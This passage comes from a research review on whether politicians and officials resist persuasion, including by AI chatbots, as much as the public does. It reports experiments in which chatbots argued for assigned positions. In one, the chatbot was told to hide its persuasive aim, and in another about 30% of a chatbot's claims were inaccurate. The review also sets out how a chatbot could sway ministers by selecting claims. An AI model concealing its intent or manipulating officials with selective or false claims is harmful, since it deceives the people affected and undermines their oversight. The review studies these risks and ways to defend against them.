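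The raw correlations ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After Kertzer adjusted for respondents' demographics, the correlations rose to between 0.76 and 0.90. He concluded that many gaps in attitudes come from demographic differences between the two groups rather than from the elites' expertise.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of graduates and 40% of other people favour a trade agreement, and that holding office doesn't change these rates. If nine in ten officials have degrees but only a third of the public do, 67% of officials and 50% of the public will favour the agreement. The 17-point gap comes entirely from the higher share of graduates among officials, but an observer might attribute it to what officials have learned in office.

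If the same were true of responses to persuasion, researchers could get a fair estimate of officials' responses by reweighting an online sample by age, education and so on. Kertzer's surveys can't show whether it is true, because they measure opinions rather than changes in opinion. A correlation also doesn't reflect a constant gap, since it would still be 1 if elites were 10 points more favourable than the public on every question.

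Guntermann and Lenz tested the same idea on the control groups of the paired experiments. Elite and public answers correlated at 0.87, without any adjustment for demographics. The researchers single out one study, on military officers and students, where the groups' answers were far apart.

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, ran a counterterrorism experiment on military officers and repeated it with students at a public university. Officers may have professional experience in counterterrorism, which most students lack. According to Guntermann and Lenz, the two groups made very different decisions.

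This is a good reason not to use students to predict what officers will decide, but its implications for persuasion are less clear. A new piece of intelligence might move both groups by the same amount, even if officers choose military action more often overall. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of military experience, because officers and students differ in age, training and the kind of person who chooses each path. Comparing officers with members of the public of the same age and education would come closer to isolating it.

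Officials and the public can still respond differently on average if they start with different views. In *Levers*, chatbots had a larger effect on people who disagreed at first than on participants as a whole. If most officers already favour a strike and most students oppose it, a chatbot arguing for the strike may move the officers less on average, even if officers and students with the same starting view respond identically.

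### Politicians who were more biased than citizens

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested whether experience makes politicians more careful decision-makers. They gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their choices with those of people outside politics. The politicians were at least as prone as other people to the four well-known biases the tasks measured.

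One task concerned sunk costs, meaning money or effort that no decision can recover. A government that has spent £500 million on a failing computer system should consider only whether finishing it is worth the remaining cost, but people often continue because of what they have already spent. The politicians did this more than the non-politicians.

The politicians were also more inclined to stick with a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo. Such an experiment describes the same policy to some participants as the current one and to others as one of several options, so any difference in support comes from the label.

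Their attitude to risk depended strongly on framing, meaning how the outcomes of a choice are described. In the usual test, the same result of a programme is described either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 of them die. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths. Finally, the politicians differed from other people in how they weighed the present against the future.

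Sheffer and colleagues thus give a reason to doubt that holding office protects people from influence. A persuader could change a politician's choice by redescribing the outcomes, without offering new facts or arguments. But the biases do not make politicians easier to persuade in general. Because politicians are more attached to sunk costs than the public is, a chatbot that argued for continuing the failing computer system might work better on them than on the public, while one that argued for cancelling it might work worse.

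The tasks also tested individual judgement, whereas a real decision to keep funding a computer system involves auditors, colleagues and officials who may notice the error. A politician may have reasons to continue that an ordinary person lacks. Cancelling would mean admitting a mistake to voters, so a tendency that looks like a bias in an experiment could help her career.

### When a politician's own party gains

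The best recent comparison is a US study, *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram 2025), which tested whether politicians are more committed than the public to fair competition between parties. Politicians appeared more committed in abstract survey questions. Large majorities of both groups supported the rights of political minorities, but politicians did so more strongly. Bram suspected that politicians are better at recognising the expected answer, so he designed an experiment in which upholding a principle meant giving something up.

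Participants read about proposals in a fictional state or local government that would weaken the minority party. In one state proposal, the governor would appoint everyone on the committee that draws voting districts, replacing a committee with members from both parties. In another, the legislature would vote on judges in groups, making it harder for the minority to object to any one of them. The local proposals would change the election method to favour the party in control, or let the top local official add members to the governing board.

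The treatment group read that their own party was in power, while the control group did not learn which party was. Everything else stayed the same, so any increase in support came from knowing that their side would gain.

Knowing who would benefit raised state legislators' support from 34 to 46 on a scale from 0 to 100, an effect of about 12 points. It raised the public's support from 44 to 56, an increase that Bram reports as 11 points because of rounding, and local officials' support by about 17 points. Legislators opposed the proposals more than the public did in both conditions, but the effect on the two groups was almost the same.

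Bram's experiment avoids the problem that Guntermann and Lenz identified, because the treatment clearly worked in all three groups. It is also larger than many earlier studies, with 486 local officials, 308 state legislators and 1,012 members of the public. Its finding that legislators and the public responded similarly is therefore better evidence than most of the null results in Kertzer's data.

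The larger effect on local officials is harder to interpret because they read only the two local proposals, while members of the public read those and the two state proposals. Part of the 6-point difference may come from the proposals rather than from who read them. Comparing the groups on the local proposals alone would be a fairer test.

Officials did not all respond alike. About a quarter of the local officials described themselves as very liberal or very conservative. These officials were less likely than moderates to support the proposals when they did not know who would benefit, but their support increased more once they knew their own party would gain. An average across officials can therefore hide differences among them that matter more than the gap between officials and the public.

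In two further experiments, Bram asked 502 local officials and 1,004 members of the public to weigh democratic principles against other things they valued. One option would have banned all political opponents from running for statewide office. Local officials seemed to care more about their party winning the next presidential election than about opposing the ban, though they cared more about fair elections than about their own salaries.

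These politicians differ greatly from cabinet members or a military general staff. Half of the local officials served communities of fewer than about 5,800 people, and a fifth of the legislators came from New Hampshire, which has an unusually large legislature. Only 3.7% of invited local officials completed the survey, and 5.4% of state legislators responded. Officials who answer surveys may be more open to outside influence than those who don't, or may have more time.

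Assistants might also have filled in some of the questionnaires on officials' behalf. To reduce this risk, CivicPulse, the non-profit that recruited the local officials, keeps a verified list of their personal contact details. Across the older studies, Guntermann and Lenz found that the results changed little when they looked only at the elite experiments that researchers had conducted in person. This makes it less likely that officials and the public looked alike because assistants had answered for the officials.

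### How many treatments were persuasive messages

Participants in Bram's experiment learned who would gain from the proposals and drew their own conclusions, without anyone arguing for the proposals. Most of the treatments in Kertzer's data also differ from persuasion by argument. Of the 90 comparisons that Guntermann and Lenz kept, 24 tested well-established psychological biases. Others varied secondary details in descriptions of imaginary people or policies.

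The clearest exception is a 2018 study by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, who gave elites and members of the public newspaper opinion articles to read. The study supplied 16 of Kertzer's 162 treatment effects. But 12 of the 16 were placebo tests, which measured whether an article on one issue changed opinions on a different issue, and the researchers had expected no effect there.

That leaves four effects, or 2.5% of the total, in which a text argued for a position and the researchers measured whether readers moved towards it. A broader definition that included framing, as in the experiments by Sheffer and colleagues, would raise the count. Including a lobbying study by Leif Helland and colleagues would also raise it, but the participants in that study, Norwegian parliamentarians and students, sent signals in an abstract game instead of making arguments about policy.

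Officials' own impressions can't fill this gap. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) used a paired experiment to compare how the American public responded to cues from international organisations with how foreign-policy elites thought it would respond. The elites underestimated the public's response. The legislators in Bram's study, by contrast, overestimated how many of their own party's legislators would support the proposals. People in politics may be no better at predicting how much a chatbot would change their colleagues' views.

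The four effects of opinion articles are relevant to AI persuasion because, in *Levers*, a written message had most of the effect of a conversation. But four effects from one study are too few to show whether officials and the public respond alike to arguments, and a chatbot, unlike an article, can respond to a reader's objections.

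## What knowledge and expertise do to persuasion

Officials usually know more about public policy than the people who take part in online experiments, and some know one subject extremely well. This may make them harder to persuade, but knowledge also affects which messages reach a person and can help her recognise good arguments as well as reject bad ones.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

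In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller built on earlier work by the psychologist William McGuire. In his model, a message changes someone's mind only if she receives it, meaning that she comes across it and understands it, and then accepts it:

$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept once received})$$

Knowledge pushes these two probabilities in opposite directions. People who follow politics closely come across more arguments and understand more of them. They are also better at noticing when an argument conflicts with their own values, and they can think of more reasons to reject it. Some invented probabilities show the result:

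| Knowledge of politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change | Chance of change if everyone receives the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

In ordinary life, moderately informed people change their minds the most, because the least informed rarely hear the message and the best informed usually reject it.

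The last column is closer to a paid experiment with a chatbot. Participants are paid to read the messages, so nearly everyone receives them, although some may skim. If the model is right, the effect in such an experiment should fall steadily as knowledge rises, even on issues where the middle group's opinions change most in ordinary life.

In government, reception depends on access, and aides decide which letters, meetings and papers reach a minister. Suppose one lobbying message in ten reaches her and she accepts a fifth of those she reads. The chance that a given message changes her mind is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the same message comes from a chatbot she consults every day, the chance that she receives it may be close to 1. The chance that it changes her mind then rises to about 0.2, even though she is no easier to convince.

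Zaller's model predicts more resistance among the well informed only when a message runs against their existing leanings. If everyone had a 0.9 probability of accepting a message that fits their leanings, the chance of change would rise with knowledge, from 0.18 for the least informed to 0.54 and then to about 0.86 for the best informed. A well-read official who already favours higher defence spending may be among the first to accept a new argument for it.

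### How much an expert should move

The reception-acceptance model says little about whether an argument is any good. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical account of how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, takes this into account. A person starts with an estimate, called the prior, and a message points to a different one. Each has a precision, which is high when there is little uncertainty about the estimate. (Formally, precision is one divided by the variance, and the formula below assumes that both uncertainties follow a bell curve.) The new estimate is an average of the two, weighted by their precisions. With *p* for the precision of the prior and *s* for that of the message, the change is:

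$$\text{shift} = \text{gap between message and prior} \times \frac{s}{s + p}$$

Suppose a layperson and an expert both start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a chatbot's message supports a position 20 points higher, at 70.

| Person and message | *p* | *s* | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 1 | 1 | 10 points |
| Expert, ordinary message | 4 | 1 | 4 points |
| Expert, evidence she recognises as strong | 4 | 4 | 10 points |
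| Expert, evidence she recognises as weak | 4 | 0.25 | 1.2 points |

The expert's prior rests on more evidence, so an ordinary message moves her less than it moves the layperson. But she can judge how strong a message's evidence is. A layperson who cannot tell strong evidence from weak moves 10 points for both, while the expert moves 10 points for strong evidence and hardly at all for weak. Even stronger evidence (*s* = 12) would move her 15 points, while the layperson would still move 10.

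A persuasion experiment could therefore reach opposite conclusions about expertise depending on the arguments it used. Experts would look almost immune to a chatbot that used only weak arguments, but they might look just like the public if it used only strong ones. To find out how expertise affects persuasion, researchers would have to vary the quality of the evidence and compare how experts and laypeople respond to each kind.

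Experts have also heard many of the facts before. Suppose a chatbot presents ten facts, and each new one adds 0.1 to the precision of its message. For a layperson who knew none of them, *s* is 1 and the shift is 10 points. An expert who knew eight has already counted those in her prior, so the two new facts give an *s* of 0.2 and she moves about 1 point. Prior knowledge would therefore reduce the advantage that chatbots seem to gain from claim density.

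The formula applies most directly to beliefs about facts. Support for a policy also depends on values, so a minister may accept a chatbot's estimate of how much revenue a tax would raise and still oppose the tax.

### What the chatbot experiments show about knowledge

The best direct evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI was more persuasive than humans by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. They tested 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that the AI's lead varied significantly only with issue knowledge and starting attitude.

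A smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that the AI's total effect was smaller. The lead is the AI's effect minus the humans' effect, so it can shrink in several ways. Each row of invented figures below produces the same leads:

| What changes as knowledge rises | AI's effect (low, high knowledge) | Humans' effect (low, high knowledge) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI persuades less | 14.0, 12.4 | 7.0, 7.0 | 7.0, 5.4 |
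| The humans persuade more | 14.0, 14.0 | 7.0, 8.6 | 7.0, 5.4 |
| Both persuade less | 14.0, 9.4 | 7.0, 4.0 | 7.0, 5.4 |

Knowledge reduces the AI's effect by 11% in the top row, not at all in the middle row, and by a third in the bottom row. Any of the three could be right, because the paper's main text breaks down the lead by knowledge but not the total effect.

The AI moved well-informed people 5.4 points more than the human persuaders did, so its own effect on them was at least 5.4 points unless the humans moved them away from the position being argued for. Knowledge at the level found in an online panel therefore does not make people immune to AI persuasion.

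Someone who knows more about health policy than most Prolific participants may just read the news, while a senior health official may have spent 20 years on the subject. Estimating the official's response from this result would mean assuming that the trend continues well beyond the levels of knowledge the researchers tested.

Lin and colleagues looked for moderators of the chatbots' total effect in their Canadian and Polish election experiments. They used a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly divides participants by their characteristics to find groups that responded differently. They gave it 19 characteristics in Canada and 18 in Poland, including education, political interest and political involvement in both. None of these three ranked first in either country, where the top places went to trust in AI and age.

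This is weak evidence that education and political interest aren't the main differences between easily persuaded people and others. The ranking reflects how often the algorithm used a characteristic to divide people, so a characteristic with a low rank may still have a real effect. Education and interest also aren't good measures of what someone knows about a particular issue.

Personalisation produced only a small gain in persuasion in *Levers*, although Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the personalised systems each participant's education and political knowledge. Pitching an argument at a participant's level therefore doesn't seem to be the main factor in persuading her.

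### Whether specialists can spot false claims

Lay participants could barely tell when a persuader was wrong, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that feeling one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims also explained more of the variation in persuaders' effects (89%) than the number of accurate claims did (75%).

A specialist should do better in her own field because she can compare claims with what she already knows. The most persuasive arrangement in *Levers* averaged 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of which (30%) were inaccurate. If a specialist had a 50% chance of spotting each false claim, independent of the others, she would miss all seven less than 1% of the time. With a 10% chance of spotting each, she would miss all seven about 48% of the time.

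How she reacts to an error matters more than the count. She might drop that claim and keep the other 21, which would weaken the chatbot's message only a little. Or she might decide the chatbot is unreliable and discount everything it has told her, which in the Bayesian formula means a lower *s* for the whole message. She also has to notice the error while reading quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given the people reading them less opportunity to evaluate its claims and think of objections.

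The closest evidence on officials comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. More than 90% of those invited took part in most groups, which avoided much of the low-response problem in other surveys of officials.

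Each official read 30 to 40 statements about international military, economic and political affairs and gave the probability that each was true. One was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

These officials could tell true statements from false ones to some extent, since the statements they were more confident in were more often true. But a 25-point difference in accuracy is small for an 80-point difference in confidence. They would have failed to spot many false statements about subjects close to their work. In office they might have looked up the figure or asked a colleague, but in the survey they had to rely on intuition. The survey also tested only how well officials judge claims, not how arguments affect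 them, because nobody was arguing for the statements.

Friedman also found that officials tend to believe a statement more because someone has put it to them. He wrote pairs of opposite claims, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010 and the reverse, and showed each official only one claim from each pair. If people judged such claims consistently, the average probabilities they gave the two versions would add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, so officials overestimated each version by about five percentage points on average. A chatbot may therefore gain a small advantage by choosing which claim to put to an official, before it gives any evidence.

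A persuader can also present only the true facts that favour its side, so that checking each claim would find nothing wrong. A specialist has a different kind of protection here, because she may know about the failed trial or the hidden cost that the chatbot left out. An official without that background would have to ask someone who has it.

### Confidence outside one's own field

If knowledge protects people from persuasion mainly within their own subject, then on many decisions a minister may be closer to an informed member of the public than to an expert. A health minister who trained as a doctor, for example, has to decide on pay disputes, computer contracts and hospital roofs, where her medical training helps very little. The specialist on these subjects is more likely to be a civil servant several levels below her.

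Seniority can still leave a policymaker feeling sure of her judgement. The officials in Friedman's surveys answered questions on a wide range of subjects, many of which must have been outside their own jobs, and they were overconfident on virtually all of them. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A group of 775 people recruited online took the same survey as one group at the National War College and were about as overconfident, so experience in national security does not seem to have made officials more aware of how much they didn't know.

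Friedman scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. An official who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time averages:

$$0.57 \times (0.9 - 1)^2 + 0.43 \times (0.9 - 0)^2 \approx 0.35$$

The average official scored 0.28, and 68% did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They had real knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled its benefit.

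Overconfidence can make an official harder or easier to persuade, depending on what she is overconfident about. In the Bayesian formula, an official who is too sure of her prior has too high a *p*. Suppose her knowledge justifies only *p* = 1, like the layperson's, but she behaves as if *p* = 4. A message with *s* = 1 then moves her 4 points when it should move her 10. She resists a well-founded correction as much as a misleading chatbot. If she instead overrates her ability to recognise good evidence, she may set *s* too high and move too far. Friedman measured certainty about statements rather than responses to arguments, so his results don't show which error is more common when someone tries to persuade an official.

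Friedman randomly assigned some officials to read about the overconfidence of earlier participants, which took them two minutes on average. They scored better than the other officials (0.274 compared with 0.291), and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. They still did worse on average than someone who answered 50% to every question. If this kind of training makes officials less sure of what they believe, it lowers *p* and may make them more responsive to a chatbot's arguments, whether or not these are sound.

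### Knowledge of persuasion and of AI

Knowing a subject is different from knowing how persuaders work or how chatbots work. A politician who has dealt with lobbyists for years may be quick to ask who gains from a proposal, even when she knows little about its details. An AI researcher may know how companies train chatbots but not whether a chatbot's claims about farm subsidies are correct.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) distinguished knowing that a chatbot is an AI from knowing that it is trying to persuade. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in *Levers*. All participants were told that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group received no further information. A second saw a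 prominent label stating that the chatbot was an AI, modelled on a European Union rule that took effect that August. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade participants.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
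| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

These shifts are measured from before the conversation to after it, with no neutral chat for comparison, but the comparisons between groups are properly randomised. The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they had talked to an AI. Learning what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect. People in that group reported arguing against it more in their heads, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they had not simply given up on the conversation.

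The experiment suggests that a vague awareness of persuasion is not enough to resist it. All participants knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, yet those who did not see the extra disclosure moved by more than 12 points. An official who knows only that interest groups use chatbots might be just as easily persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their disclosure combined several pieces of information, so it is unclear which mattered, and that its effect may weaken as people get used to it.

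A more general warning can also reduce AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short text explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in participants' views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

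In one of the experiments, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. Together, the general warning and this detail reduced the change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from the extra detail, but the general warning seems to account for most of the reduction.

The percentage may be too low or too high. Orchinik and Rand had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, and their chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting view. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has persuaded them. Some of the measured change may therefore not have been persuasion, in which case the warning removed more than half of the persuasion that did occur. On the other hand, people who have just read a warning about manipulation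 may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot changed their minds, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

Existing familiarity with AI may offer less protection. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants play the part of a language model being trained. The exercise reduced the share of people whom an AI later persuaded across three scenarios, including a hotel recommendation. Participants' prior expertise and experience with AI did not significantly predict whether the AI persuaded them. However, the estimate for expertise is compatible with odds of persuasion from about a third lower to a fifth higher, so expertise could still have a modest benefit.

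A warning may help officials less than it helped online participants if their work has already made them suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the intent to persuade was already obvious. But suspicion learned from dealing with lobbyists may not extend to a chatbot that looks like a neutral assistant. If someone secretly instructs a chatbot to influence a minister, her own office would have to warn her in advance.

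Such a warning could also make her ignore good advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in participants' trust in AI generally, but they say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical. In the Bayesian example, halving the layperson's shift from 10 points to 5 means treating the message as a third as precise as before. If the chatbot was right and the expert applied the same discount to evidence she would otherwise recognise as strong, her shift would also fall from 10 points to 5.

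## Motivated reasoning among politicians and officials

An official's judgment of an argument depends on what she wants to be true as well as on what she knows. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. Psychologists distinguish accuracy motives (wanting the right answer, whatever it is) from directional motives (wanting a particular answer). A person with a directional motive looks for faults in the evidence against her preferred answer and accepts the evidence for it with little scrutiny. Most people have both kinds of motive. For example, a transport minister who has promised a new railway needs to know what it will cost, but she also wants the figure to be low.

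### One table with two sets of labels

A minister who rejects a critical report may be protecting her policy, or the report may be poor. To tell these apart, researchers use questions with only one right answer, such as which supplier in this invented table has the higher rate of satisfaction:

| Supplier | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 168 | 32 |
| B | 600 | 200 |

Supplier B has more satisfied users than Supplier A, but a lower satisfaction rate: 75% (600 of 800) compared with 84% (168 of 200). Some participants see these neutral labels, while others see the same numbers for a "public" and a "private" supplier. If supporters of public services make more mistakes than other participants when the private supplier has the higher satisfaction rate, but not when the labels are neutral, poor arithmetic can't explain the difference.

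In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take tests of this kind, and 954 responded. Danish councils are responsible for schools, roads and elderly care, and politicians there have long argued over how much of this work private firms should do. With neutral labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors chose correctly, whatever they thought about private provision. With the real labels, councillors whose views fitted the result best were right 84% to 98% of the time, while those whose views conflicted with it most were right only 38% to 61% of the time.

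The councillors who liked the result did better than those who saw neutral labels, so some of their right answers probably came from preference rather than arithmetic. When 1,006 members of the public later took the same tests, they showed a clear bias on schools but not on roads, though their results did not differ significantly from the councillors'.

The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the bias. In another experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five rows of results for a public and a private rehabilitation provider. Every row favoured the same provider, with success rates of about 83% and 75%. When the private provider did better, the extra rows mainly helped councillors who welcomed that result, and the gap in accuracy between them and those who didn't grew from 28 points with one row to 50 with five.

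This increase is less certain than the bias itself. It was statistically significant only when the private provider won, and only in the comparison of one row with five. The public showed no significant increase, but the difference between the public and the councillors was not significant either.

Among lay participants, chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive. The Danish result is a reason to doubt that extra claims would work as well on a politician who dislikes the conclusion. But the extra rows in that study repeated one finding in a form that took effort to read, whereas a chatbot can do the arithmetic for her and try a different argument if she objects.

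### When politicians have to justify an answer

Ministers have to defend their decisions to parliament, journalists and voters. This might make them more careful, since having to give reasons often makes ordinary people more careful in experiments. Researchers tested the idea on 889 Danish councillors in late 2014 and on 2,109 members of the public two years later. Participants saw a table showing satisfaction with two providers of elder care. Some were told beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed.

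| Estimated share choosing correctly | Result fits their views | Result conflicts with their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to justify an answer made councillors more biased and made the public, if anything, less biased. The decrease among the public was only marginally significant, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was significant.

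Carelessness probably doesn't explain the councillors' errors. In a related experiment, 718 councillors read about two schools, and those who had to justify their choice spent 21% longer reading the information (29.3 seconds compared with 24.3). That experiment measured effort rather than bias, but together the results suggest that councillors used the extra effort to defend views they already held.

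Experienced councillors accounted for the increase in bias, while those elected a year earlier showed no detectable change. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these favoured their side, and more often raised other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. They may have learned this in office, but the analysis was exploratory, and finding an effect in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

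When nobody had to give reasons, councillors and the public did not differ significantly. A paired experiment that did not ask for reasons would therefore have suggested that the public was a good substitute for politicians. In most chatbot experiments, participants likewise never have to defend their new opinion.

### Officials who are supposed to be impartial

Voters expect politicians to take sides, but many officials have a duty to be neutral. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, which then ran British foreign aid. They adapted an experiment by Dan Kahan and others. Some staff saw a table on whether a skin cream cured rashes, and the rest saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether a higher minimum wage raised the incomes of the poorest 40%.

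Staff read the skin-cream table correctly 65% of the time, but the minimum-wage table only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Their politics also affected their answers. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, staff who most favoured equal incomes were 6.3 points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the table correctly. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage helped the poor, staff who most favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly.

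These political effects are too small to explain the 20-point drop. If staff had misread only unwelcome results, those who welcomed the result should have done as well as they did with the skin cream. By a rough calculation from the published figures, even staff whose politics most favoured the result would have been right only about 55% of the time when the table showed the minimum wage hurting the poor and 47% when it showed it helping, compared with 72% and 58% for the matching skin-cream tables. The minimum-wage text described a more complicated situation, which may have confused people on both sides.

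Staff with economics degrees were about 7 points more accurate overall, but Banuri and colleagues found no sign that the minimum-wage version affected them less. Discussion may improve accuracy. At a retreat, 81 of the British department's economists answered alone in the morning, and nearly all answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12%, but the economists had already seen the question, so practice could be the reason.

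Judges did better when tested on the work of their own profession. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two legal cases to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One case concerned a law against leaving junk or debris in a wildlife reserve. The defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were helping migrants, and half that they were building a border fence. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, which supported abortion in one version and opposed it in the other.

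These details were irrelevant to the legal questions, such as whether a refillable container counts as junk. Even so, members of the public ruled differently depending on how the details fitted their cultural values, and students did the same to a slightly lesser extent. Judges and lawyers did not, although the judges were as culturally divided as the public over issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana.

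This null result is more informative than many of those in Kertzer's data. Kahan and colleagues calculated that about 225 people in each professional group would give more than an 80% chance of detecting a bias half as large as the public's. They attribute the judges' resistance to "situation sense", the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's term for a trained ability to notice which features of a case matter. Their results suggest that it works within a professional's own field but not on political questions outside it.

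People who become judges may have differed from others before they studied law, so the experiment can't prove that legal training caused their resistance. If training did cause it, a military lawyer reviewing a strike might be similarly resistant. A minister choosing between a railway and a hospital has no comparable method for deciding. The development staff also had a duty of impartiality, but their politics still affected their answers, so requiring neutrality doesn't seem to be enough.

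### Different motives or different beliefs

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have objected that apparent bias can come from different prior beliefs instead of different motives. Researchers can't assign these beliefs at random. An inspector who has read ten studies in which public schools did better may reasonably suspect that a table showing the opposite is unusual or wrong, even if she doesn't care which kind of school is better.

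The disagreement is partly about how people should treat surprising evidence. Kahan and colleagues hold that readers should weigh new evidence by how sound the method is, not by whether the result agrees with what they already think. This is a good rule when readers can inspect the method. Otherwise, a surprising result may itself suggest a fault, as when a thermometer shows 45°C on a winter morning.

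In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that people with opposed views usually move in the same direction when they receive the same information. Supporters of a policy might move from 80 to 85 on a scale of support, and opponents from 20 to 25. The groups would still be 60 points apart, but the information would have persuaded both. This is compatible with the Danish results, which measured whether councillors could read a table correctly, not how officials revise their opinions when they receive real evaluation results.

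Prior beliefs, rather than motivated reasoning, are least likely to explain the finding on judges, because knowing who left the containers doesn't help a judge decide what the word "junk" means in law. They are a much more plausible explanation for the evidence on development staff. Someone who sincerely believes that minimum wages hurt the poor may fall back on that belief when a table confuses her. Prior beliefs could also explain the basic Danish result, although the researchers had told councillors to judge from the information in front of them.

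The experiment with extra rows seems harder to explain by priors. In the Bayesian formula, a reader with a prior precision of 4 gives her prior 80% of the weight when the message has a precision of 1, but only 44% when it has a precision of 5. More evidence should therefore have made the councillors' earlier views matter less, but the gap between councillors grew. However, the longer table may have discouraged some of them from doing the arithmetic, so they guessed from what they already believed, which would widen the gap even if they had no motive to reach a particular answer.

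The justification experiment is better evidence of motive. The researchers randomly chose which councillors had to give reasons, and this requirement didn't change what councillors already believed about private care. If those beliefs had been the only cause of the bias, the requirement should not have increased it. However, having to write an argument may have reminded experienced councillors of other things they knew about private care, which they then used when they should have used only the table.

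### A chatbot that seems to be on the other side

An official with a motive to resist persuasion may look for reasons to distrust the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

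Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts linking Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, to that party, and included a photograph of him and one of its leading politicians.

| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
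|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | (baseline) |
| Biased against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. The stronger warning also lowered the share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. A statement that AI systems can be biased, without naming a side, had no detectable effect.

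People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, which fits a directional motive, but discounting a biased source can also be sensible. DiGiuseppe and Robison offer some evidence on which was happening, because several of the mistaken views conflicted with the position of the participant's own party. For example, if a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, its argument against rent control should seem more credible to her, because it goes against its supposed bias. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken view matched the party's position. This suggests that some people were resisting a perceived opponent, although they may not have known which party held which position.

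Officials may already have received similar warnings from their own side. President Trump, for example, has issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. In the experiment, the effect of the warnings did not differ significantly between strong and weak partisans, so it gives no support for expecting an especially large effect on politicians because they are committed partisans. Most of the persuasive effect remained even with the stronger warning, so an official who thinks a chatbot is hostile may still change her mind.

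### A chatbot that agrees

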